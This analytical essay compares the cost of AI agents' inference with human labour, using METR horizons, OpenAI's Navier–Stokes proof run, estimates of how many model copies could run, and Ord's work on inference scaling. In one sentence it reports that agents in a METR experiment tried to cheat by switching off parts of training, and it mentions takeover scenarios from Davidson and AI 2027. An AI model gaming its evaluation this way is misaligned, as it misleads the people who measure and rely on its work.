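Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on 90-minute tasks, and every failed run uses up a $10 limit. Each success then costs $11.29 on average, with $1.29 for the successful run and $10 for a failed one. An engineer would charge $180, so counting failures raises GPT-5's cost from 0.7% to about 6% of the engineer's. Counting failures also raises costs for o1 and o3, which spend heavily on runs that fail, but barely changes them for most other models.

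Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent can never do, and someone has to check which attempts succeeded. Most jobs lack the automatic scoring that METR's tasks have. Suppose a company has 120 tasks that would each take an engineer 90 minutes. The agent tries each task once, at the costs above, and an engineer does the tasks it fails.

| Arrangement | Inference | Checking | Engineer's work on tasks | Total |
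|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer does everything | $0 | $0 | $21,600 | $21,600 |
| Agent tries first, checking is free | $677 | $0 | $10,800 | $11,477 |
| Engineer checks each result for 20 minutes | $677 | $4,800 | $10,800 | $16,277 |
| Engineer also rejects half of the agent's successes | $677 | $4,800 | $16,200 | $21,677 |

The company saves nothing in the last row, even though inference is only 3% of its costs. An agent that was right more often, or whose work was easier to check, would help it far more than free inference would.

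The last row is pessimistic, because an engineer could often repair rejected work instead of starting again. But its rejection rate is realistic for some software. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

The 3% estimate has other weaknesses that are harder to quantify. METR's data gives only the total number of tokens for most runs, so the reply multiplies that total by the average of each model's input and output prices. This method is crude because agents may read far more text than they write, although it roughly matched the few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded. The reply also takes prices from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, and these can be too high. OpenRouter listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price.

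The human cost used in the ratio is probably too high. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, and METR says an experienced employee would often be faster. If that employee needed a third of the time, a cost ratio of 3% would become 9%.

METR's tasks may also differ from ordinary work. They are self-contained and have clear goals, and agents do worse on messier tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discusses, and argues that AI companies train their models on similar problems. But such training would not hide a rising trend unless it helped more with longer tasks or newer models.

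### Tasks beyond the horizon

A low cost ratio at the time horizon doesn't mean that agents are cheap on much longer tasks. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, models an agent whose cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's cost grows only in proportion to it. In a simple version, the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of the work, so its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. If every attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge,

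*cost ratio = 3% × 2^(task length ÷ horizon)*

The agent costs 6% as much as the person on tasks at its horizon, 24% at three times the horizon and 96% at five times. On longer tasks, the person is cheaper. If inference became ten times cheaper, the agent would cost no more than the person on tasks up to about 8.4 times its horizon. Doubling the horizon would raise the limit further, to ten times the old horizon, and at the recent rate that takes about three months.

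These limits are optimistic because they assume that checking the agent's work costs nothing. On a task five times as long as its horizon, the agent succeeds once in 32 attempts, and someone has to find the attempt that worked. The agent does somewhat better than this on long tasks if failures become less frequent as the work goes on.

An employer can also spend more on each attempt. Greenblatt expects that, in areas where results are easy to check, eight times as much inference might double an agent's horizon. Because the tasks are then twice as long, each doubling makes an hour of work four times as expensive. An employer whose agent cost 3% as much as a person could extend its horizon almost sixfold before it cost as much as the person. If horizons doubled every three months, agents at the original cost would take about seven and a half months to catch up. So people may pay a high price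 to have a human-level system early, even though agents are cheap now.

### Agents on a research problem

In July 2026, METR introduced the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent improves something by at least as much as a person could with the same money. The measure suits work where more effort keeps producing better results, and the budget includes the cost of running experiments.

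METR tried its new metric on a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work to speed up training by 1%. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500. METR considers this figure very uncertain.

The agents started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR checked it. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. Paying people to achieve that 1.5% would have cost roughly $3,750, so if Opus 4.8 used its whole budget, it cost about 2.7 times as much as human work for the same result. The best expenditure horizon was $3,300, meaning that people were the better choice for budgets above that amount.

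This is far from 3%, but the work is very different. The volunteers had already made dozens of improvements, so few easy ones were left, and each new idea needed expensive tests. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. All the models METR tested are now out of date, and the experiment didn't measure people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use agents.

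### What a company spends per employee

OpenAI's figures for its own staff show how a low cost per task can still lead to a large total bill. Its median researcher uses at least $600 of inference a day, which is over 60% of the engineer's daily pay. If AI work costs 3% as much as the engineer's, that daily spending would buy as much work as the engineer does in about 21 days.

OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. To do 21 days of human work in those 3.1 days, the agents would have to be about seven times as fast as people and never waste a run. The comparison is rough, since it sets the median researcher's spending against a count for the whole research staff. But agents do fail, and researchers probably use them for some work they would never have paid a person to do, so OpenAI is probably getting much less than $20,000 worth of labour for each $600.

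## A real run that cost millions: the Navier–Stokes proof

In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI spent millions of dollars in under four days on a handful of math problems, but it ran so many agents that each one probably cost only a few dollars an hour.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly under these equations, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, even if the only outside force on the fluid is smooth. The proof settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

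OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run in which agents used an unreleased model, still in training, that was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set the model to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid stays smooth, and others that it doesn't.

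Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours answering the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

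Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had together solved closely related problems. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

### What the run cost

OpenAI published the number of tokens its agents wrote but no dollar figure, so the estimates come from what its staff told reporters. Executives on a press call put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

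The executives' figure seems to cover Navier–Stokes alone. Bubeck's figure might cover every problem the agents tried, since Quanta Magazine gives it right after the number of messages the agents sent in the whole effort. The 10,000 agents were only the group that solved Navier–Stokes.

The token counts allow a rough check on the cost. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, 130 billion of them for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for its public model, lists a price of $50 per million tokens written, or half that for work that can wait. The Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million at the full price, or $3.25 million at the lower one. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates $15 million for all 300 billion, but notes that outsiders don't know what the internal model costs to run.

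These figures leave out the cost of everything the agents read. If the agents reread 20 stored tokens for each one they wrote, that would add $2.6 million to the Navier–Stokes bill at Astra's prices. On the other hand, OpenAI doesn't pay its own profit margin. "Several million dollars" is plausible for Navier–Stokes alone, but nobody outside the company can be much more precise.

### The cost of an agent-hour

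An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour:

*cost per agent-hour = total bill ÷ (number of agents × hours each one ran)*

Suppose the bill was $5 million. Over 88 hours, that is about $1.4 million a day. If 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they ran for 880,000 agent-hours, at $5.68 each. So "a million dollars a day" paid for thousands of cheap agents here rather than one expensive one.

The group probably didn't have 10,000 agents from the start. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after it had the Euler solution, which took about 50 hours to find. If the group reached its full size only then, it ran at that size for at most 38 hours. The table shows how this and the other uncertainties affect the result.

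| Assumption | Navier–Stokes bill | Agent-hours | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents for 88 hours | $5 million | 880,000 | $5.68 |
| 10,000 agents for the last 38 hours only | $5 million | 380,000 | $13.16 |
| The $5 million covers all problems, divided by tokens written | $2.2 million | 880,000 | $2.46 |
| Astra's full price for tokens written | $6.5 million | 880,000 | $7.39 |

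Even if the run cost $10 million, each of its 380,000 agent-hours would cost about $26, less than a quarter of the engineer's $120 an hour.

The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 coding agents for 30 days. If the agents never stopped, they ran for a total of 72,000 agent-hours, at about $18 each. Steinberger's bill was about a quarter of the illustrative $5 million, but each agent-hour cost about three times as much.

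### Agent-hours and human hours

An agent-hour can represent more or less work than a human working hour. If there were 880,000 agent-hours, the agents wrote about 148,000 tokens in each, roughly five times as many as Epoch AI assumes a person thinks in an hour. But OpenAI told its groups to try a variety of approaches, and most of those presumably failed. A thousand agents that spend a day on a bad idea use 24,000 agent-hours and may do no useful work.

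At $120 an hour, $5 million pays for about 41,700 hours of work, or 21 years of one person's working time. The run was cheaper than human labour if mathematicians would have needed more hours than that to find the proof.

Nobody knows whether human mathematicians would have found the proof. They had failed to solve the problem for decades, which suggests that it required a great deal of work. But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had already developed, without using AI, a method that produces singularities (points where the speed becomes infinite). Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work. Their method still needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth. If four people could have done that in five years, employing them would have cost about as much as the run.

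Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, roughly estimates the human labour needed for the formal checking. Cook starts from an old rule of thumb that a person takes 40 hours to translate one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form that a computer can check, and supposes that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long. The 166-page proof would then take 132,800 hours, which would cost $15.9 million at the engineer's rate. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even with a factor of 5 the work would take a person more than 16 years. GPT-6 Astra did it in 17 hours. OpenAI hasn't said how many copies of the model it used or what they cost.

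### Why the run says little about ordinary jobs

Even if an agent-hour is cheap in mathematics, an AI accountant or lawyer might not be. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so people only need to confirm that the statement it proves is the one they meant. This makes it practical to run thousands of agents when only one group has to succeed. If a law firm had 10,000 agents each draft a contract, somebody would have to read the drafts to find the good one. At 20 minutes a draft and an engineer's hourly rate, that would cost $400,000.

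The agents also had one well-defined question to answer, whereas most jobs include deciding what to work on and dealing with other people. OpenAI's staff did much of that work themselves, choosing the problems, moving agents between them and deciding when to pass ideas from one group to another. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared their role to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups".

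### Who would pay for such a result

OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, which would not have covered a bill of several million dollars. The proof also has no obvious commercial use. Metz writes in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that the problem "has no clear practical value".

OpenAI says it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. Willison thinks the company saw a chance to show off its latest model. A famous proof is good advertising for a company that sells AI, so it can easily be worth more to OpenAI than to a mathematics department. OpenAI also had a reason to pay for speed, because it believed that others had already solved Millennium problems. A run that cost half as much but took a month might have been worth far less.

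The proof also meets two of the conditions that make an expensive worker worth paying for, because no person had produced it and everyone can use it once it exists. A problem with more practical value could justify spending much more.

Five million dollars is a small sum for a large technology company. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend that much on buildings and equipment about every four minutes in 2026. Governments and many ordinary companies could afford it too. It is fifty years' salary for a mathematician who earns $100,000 a year.

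In September, a customer couldn't have paid to do this run, because OpenAI wasn't selling the model. A customer could attempt something similar with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lets its largest customers use 40 million Astra tokens a minute, and the Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 25 million a minute on average. But the text the agents read might have pushed them over the limit, and Astra might not have found the proof.

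The cost of such a run should fall. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, told Metz that the run was a "very expensive process" but that the cost of running AI tends to drop. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed test score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $5 million run would cost about $385,000 after one year and $30,000 after two.

### Important results that cost far less

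Some valuable results already cost much less. The Euler solution took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or at most 5,000 agent-hours. At $5.68 per agent-hour, that is about $28,000, less than 1% of the illustrative Navier–Stokes cost.

In August 2026, OpenAI published new results on ten problems on which mathematicians and computer scientists had made no progress for at least a decade. They include a limit on how densely spheres can fill space in many dimensions. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 per result, at the prices of Sol, one of its public models. However, OpenAI found the solutions with an early internal version of Astra, and the figure excludes the cost of writing up and formally checking the arguments. It may also exclude problems that the model tried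 and failed to solve.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count how often AI models fail to solve open math problems. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open and interesting enough that a person who solved one could publish in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt and no human guidance. A solution counted only if the model wrote it as a complete Lean proof.

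GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra's 68 attempts, at up to $300 each, cost its operator at most $20,400, or up to about $10,000 per solution. That would pay for less than eleven days of the engineer's time, and a mathematician would be very lucky to solve such a problem that quickly, so the public model was almost certainly cheaper than people for these two problems. The cost of solving the other 66 remains unknown, since a larger budget might not have helped.

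Easier problems cost less. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures, mostly minor, from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, at an average of at most $167 per success, including the cost of failed attempts.

OpenAI also paid for failed attempts, since nobody could tell in advance which of the Millennium problems its agents would solve. At Astra's full price, the 170 billion tokens the agents wrote on problems other than Navier–Stokes would cost $8.5 million. If OpenAI had to try all those problems to find one it could solve, the proof cost closer to $15 million than to $6.5 million.

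## How many copies could run at first

A developer that has just trained a human-level system can use the same chips to run copies of it. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this fact to estimate how many GPT-4 copies OpenAI could run.

### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4's training run. Davidson took an outside estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and assumed that the run lasted about four months. If it took 115 days, which is about 10 million seconds, the chips performed

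*3 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 10⁷ seconds = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second*

He then estimated the number of operations GPT-4 uses per token. He assumed that OpenAI had followed the "Chinchilla" rule, which says that about 20 tokens of text per parameter produces the best model for a given amount of training computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-4 would use about 10¹² operations for each token it writes.

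*3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 3 million tokens per second*

*3 million ÷ 10 tokens per second for each copy = 300,000 copies*

The ten tokens a second come from Davidson's definition of expert-level AI, in which each token is worth a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. GPT-4 was well below that level, so the 300,000 copies are not equivalent to 300,000 human workers. A "copy" here means one of the many tasks that a single stored model can work on at once. The chips wouldn't have enough memory for 300,000 separate models.

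The 2024 post that compared a hundred million AGIs to the US workforce provides a rough check on Davidson's figure. It gives an estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT users, that OpenAI produced about 9 million tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 900,000 copies, three times Davidson's figure, though OpenAI had more chips by then.

The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. A model with twice as many parameters needs twice as many chips to train on the same text in the same time, and then twice as many to run each copy. What remains is

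*copies = 3 × tokens of training text ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second for each copy)*

So the number of copies goes up when developers train on more text. Davidson assumed each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which gives 3 million copies of a "GPT-5" and 30 million of a "GPT-6". (OpenAI's real models with those names may not fit this pattern.) If GPT-6 were as good at AI research as OpenAI's staff, he wrote, the company's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions. He thought it could then take less than a year for AI to become able to overthrow humanity.

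### Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's figures

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, based his estimate on prices instead of operations in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027. An A100 cost about $1 an hour, and $1 bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At that rate, a trillion tokens an hour equals the thinking of 167 million people, which he rounded to 200 million. Half the chips would run experiments, and the other half would run 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents".

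He also cites an estimate by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can trade copies for speed, replacing *k*³ copies with one that is *k*² times as fast. If *k* is 5, one copy working 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. Total output falls by four fifths, but work in which each step depends on the last gets done much sooner.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train "powerful AI" could run "millions of instances" of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. This estimate is part of a definition he first gave in 2024 and repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The number of instances matches the size he projects for computing clusters in about 2027. He based the speed on the models of 2024, which could write a page in about 20 seconds. To convey the risks, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than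 any Nobel Prize winner.

| Estimate | Chips it counts | Speed of one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | the training chips | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Davidson, "GPT-6" | the training chips | 10 tokens a second | 30 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | half of a fleet of tens of millions | 1.7 tokens a second | 100 million |
| Amodei, about 2027 | the training chips | 10 to 100 times human speed | millions |

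Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how fast a person thinks. If Aschenbrenner had used Davidson's estimate of ten tokens a second, he would have got about 14 million copies, half of Davidson's figure for GPT-6. If Amodei's "millions" means 3 million copies, they would do the work of 30 million to 300 million people.

Davidson and Aschenbrenner disagree about the cost of a token. In Davidson's estimate, it rises tenfold with each generation because the models get larger. Aschenbrenner expects it to stay the same because better algorithms will make up for the larger models, and he notes that GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release.

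All three assume that a token from the machine is worth at least about as much as a token of human thought. The 2024 post on AGI populations considers the case where it is worth less. One of its methods assumes that a copy needs as much computation as a human brain, which it puts at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and estimates that 22 million copies could run in 2030. If the system needs 100 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, the number falls to about 220,000. If it needs 10,000 times as many, the number falls to 2,200, which is fewer than the number of people who do AI research today.

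### Would the first count last?

The initial number of copies might not matter for long if AI keeps improving and companies keep buying chips. The post therefore describes an "AI coldsnap", in which AI reaches human level and stays there for years. This could happen if researchers hit a technical limit, governments order a pause, or developers keep their own promises to stop. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of new chips, or the next training run might take a long time to prepare.

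A commenter objected that the developer wouldn't be limited to its own chips, even in a coldsnap. If a copy can do any remote job, the developer could outbid every other customer for rented computing power, pay for it with what the copies earn, and keep doing so until most of the world's chips run AGI. Thieves or rival developers might also run copies. Another commenter replied that much of the world's computing power is tied up in long contracts and that customers take time to decide to buy.

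The objection assumes that a copy earns more than it costs. If the chips for one copy rent for $500 an hour and the copy does work worth $120 an hour, the developer loses $380 on every hour it rents. The system would stay mostly on the developer's own chips, apart from the few uses worth at least $500 an hour. So the first count is a good guide to how many copies of an expensive system would run in the following months, but a cheap system could probably outgrow it in that time.

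### A hundred times more inference

A developer can make a system more capable by training it more or by letting it do more computation on each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay Toby Ord wrote in February 2025, considers what happens if most future progress comes from the second method, inference scaling. OpenAI's o1 had recently shown that a model could do much better on hard mathematics by reasoning for longer, and larger training runs were reportedly bringing only modest gains.

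Ord argues that if a system needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks, which would reduce Davidson's 300,000 copies to 3,000.

The 1% figure is probably too low if, as Ord intends, the comparison is with an equally capable system that gained its ability through training. By his rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a 25-fold increase in training. That much extra training would normally produce a model with five times as many parameters, which costs five times as much to run. The developer could therefore run 60,000 copies of the larger model or 3,000 copies of the one that reasons for longer, which is 5% as many.

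In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) adds that the copies might be slower instead of fewer. The developer could run 300,000 copies at a hundredth of the speed and get the same amount of work per day as from fewer copies at full speed. Amodei's geniuses would then think at human speed or slower.

More inference also raises the cost of using a system, perhaps by as much as ten times for each tenfold increase. Ord had expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour, so that a developer could use them at a large profit and spend the profit on more chips. Whether a hundredfold increase in inference makes a system more expensive than a person depends on the starting cost, for which the table uses GPT-4 Turbo's price of 3 cents per 1,000 tokens.

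| Speed of human thought | Cost of an hour's work | With 100 times the inference | Increase needed to reach $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | $0.18 | $18 | 667 times |
| 10 tokens a second (Davidson) | $1.08 | $108 | 111 times |

On Aschenbrenner's assumption, the system would still cost much less than an engineer. On Davidson's, the two would cost about the same.

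If the first systems do cost more than people, Ord sees a benefit, because researchers could study them for safety work and developers could show them to the world's leaders before the systems transform society. This period would last longer the further the cost starts above human wages. With 1,000 times the inference, the system in the second row costs $1,080 an hour, nine times as much as the engineer. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for fixed test scores, it would match the engineer's in about ten months. At Newman's slower rate, this would take just under two years.

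Three thousand copies would be plenty for a demonstration and might be enough to speed up AI research. If they worked at human speed around the clock, they would do as much each day as 9,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The 2024 post estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of researchers are behind current progress. The developer might use most of its copies to build a successor, and safety researchers would have to compete for the rest.

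### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the parameters it learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Ord argues that inference scaling makes this theft less worthwhile because the thief still has to pay to run the model. If training costs $100 million and the thief plans to spend $10 million running the model, stealing the weights saves 91% of the total cost. If the same work takes 100 times as much inference, running the model costs $1 billion and the theft saves only 9%.

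This applies to thieves who want to use a model on a large scale. The GovAI version says only that theft becomes "somewhat" less valuable, and adds that the danger from some kinds of misuse may grow. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to a few questions, and can afford to spend a lot on each. With enough inference, more existing models can give those answers.

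When developers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. That is too much to spend on an ordinary programming task, but a criminal might pay it for a way into other people's computers.

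### Open-weight models

Ord expected inference scaling to make open-weight models less important too, for much the same reason. Giving away a model is valuable to users if it is cheap to run, because the developer has already paid for the training. If most of the cost comes from running the model, users have to pay that themselves, so open-weight models would be less useful to the public and would also spread dangerous abilities less widely.

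They show little sign of fading so far. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open-weight model became available with the date of the first publicly sold closed model to match its score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it was only 64 days behind. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

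Other measurements show a gap of several months. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka's figures may therefore make open models look somewhat better than they are.

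Ord's prediction was about the cost of running these models, though, so their prices are better evidence than their test scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. Users of this open model don't face the large running costs that Ord thought might put them off. Chinese open models in general are "drastically cheaper to use" than the leading American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

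Ord was right that running a model can be the hard part. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after introducing Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. But Moonshot still planned to release the weights, which would let other companies run the model on their own chips. When inference is expensive, a developer with a good model and too few chips has more reason to publish its weights. Ord's argument omits this incentive, which weighs against his conclusion.

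None of this refutes his prediction, which applies only if most of the progress comes from using more inference on each task. If a future open model needed $1,000 of inference to do a day's work and a closed model needed $100 to do the same work, few companies would choose the open one.

### Better answers for richer users

Everyone who paid for an early chatbot got about the same quality of answer. Ord compares this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as everybody else. With inference scaling, a user who spends more can get a better answer, and by early 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

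Ord expects the extra money to help most with tasks where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and with work that takes people a long time. A user might spend 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard proof and nothing extra on an email. Developers can't target training like this, because a larger model costs more to run on every task.

OpenAI's o3 scored 12 percentage points higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles when it used 172 times as much computing power, and within 19 months anyone could buy a better result very cheaply. If progress continues at this rate, richer users will mainly be paying for earlier access, which still matters a great deal to a trader, an army or a rival AI company.

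### Limits based on training

Several laws decide which AI models need extra oversight by how much computation went into training them. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Ord points out that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below both, but with 10,000 times the usual inference it might perform like one trained with 10²⁷. (By his rule of thumb, the gain is nearer 600-fold than 1,000-fold, which would still put the model above both thresholds.)

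A model often stops improving long before it has used 10,000 times as much inference, and researchers have to find new methods before it can benefit from more. Cost also limits how much inference someone can use. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the inference costs $100. Someone could evade the threshold for a few important questions, but doing so for millions of users would be expensive.

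In the February essay, Ord concluded that inference scaling could "break" this approach to regulation. In the GovAI version, he says that it complicates the approach, and he gives a good reason for keeping the thresholds. Heavily trained models can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed the thresholds. He suggests that regulators test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already tells developers to take inference into account.

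A large training run works best in one huge data centre, but a developer can spread inference over many smaller ones. Ord expects this to weaken export controls on chips and the monitoring of data centres. It might also let smaller companies compete, since they would need less money before serving their first customer.

### Training a cheap system with an expensive one

All these consequences depend on the extra inference being used to answer customers. A laboratory could instead use it for distillation, training a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. Ord considers this possibility in the same essay, and it could undermine much of his argument about an expensive period.

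His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. At its core was a model that looked at a position and estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. It learned in a cycle:

1. The model played 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, it searched through thousands of possible continuations, which made it play much better but took far more computation.
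2. DeepMind trained the model to predict, without searching, the moves that the search had chosen and the results of the games.
3. The improved model played the next 25,000 games, again with search.

Ord calls this "iterated distillation and amplification". The search amplifies the model's ability but uses a lot of compute per move, and the training distils that ability back into a model that needs little compute to run. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind continued the training for 40 days, which Ord estimates was about 1,160 cycles of this process.

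By then, the model had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The cheap version, without search, could therefore play like a professional. If the same method worked for language models, a developer might simultaneously have an expensive system that was far better than people and a cheap one that roughly matched them, so human-level work might never go through an expensive period.

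The supply of expensive answers limits how fast a laboratory can do this. In the GPT-4 example, 3,000 copies produce 30,000 useful tokens a second, or about 2.6 billion a day. They would need more than ten years to write 10 trillion tokens, enough to train GPT-4 from scratch, but about four days to write 10 billion tokens for improving an existing model. A laboratory would therefore probably start from the model it already had, as DeepMind did.

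Ord is unsure whether the full cycle would work for language models. It might stop helping after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, or work only in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In October 2025, he added that no laboratory appeared to have succeeded with it, which "should give pause".

A single round of distillation is much better established. Latent Space credits it with part of the 13-fold fall in the cost of GPT-5.4-level ability. A similar drop would bring a system that costs ten times as much as an engineer below the engineer's cost. But it wouldn't show that a laboratory can repeat the cycle hundreds of times, as DeepMind did with Go.

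Distillation could also hide the expensive period. A company might run its expensive system only inside the laboratory, use it to train a cheap successor, and release the successor. The public and most politicians would never see a human-level system that was too expensive to use widely, and would lose the warning Ord hoped for. The EU's rules might not help because, as Ord reads them, they require oversight only once a company puts the model on the European market. He therefore wants companies to disclose what their best systems can do and what they plan to build next.

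Outsiders already have an incomplete view of what laboratories have built. Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he tracks before public ones did. The public learned of the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof because OpenAI decided to announce the result.

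## AI 2027 with cheap copies and with expensive ones

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and uses its AI models mainly to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 its models have automated coding, and by December they are far better than people at every cognitive task. In one ending, AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. At publication, Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for these events, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

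In the AI 2027 scenario, almost everything the company OpenBrain achieves that year depends on running hundreds of thousands of copies of its models at once. Agent-2, its best model in January, triples the pace of algorithmic progress. Agent-3 follows in March and matches the best human engineers at coding. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any person.

| Month in 2027 | Model | Copies | Speed compared with human thought | Pace of algorithmic progress |
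|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 times |
| June | Agent-3 | 250,000 | not stated | 10 times |
| September | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50 times | about 50 times |

The last column shows how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI. Better algorithms have historically produced about half of AI progress, and more computing power has produced the rest. Computing power grows at its normal rate in the scenario, so a pace of ten in June means that AI as a whole improves about five times as fast.

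The scenario gives relative prices for the public versions. Agent-1-mini, which OpenBrain releases in late 2026, costs a tenth as much as Agent-1. Agent-3-mini comes out in July 2027 at a tenth of the cost of Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain makes it by distillation, so that serving customers won't take too many chips from research.

### Where the copies come from

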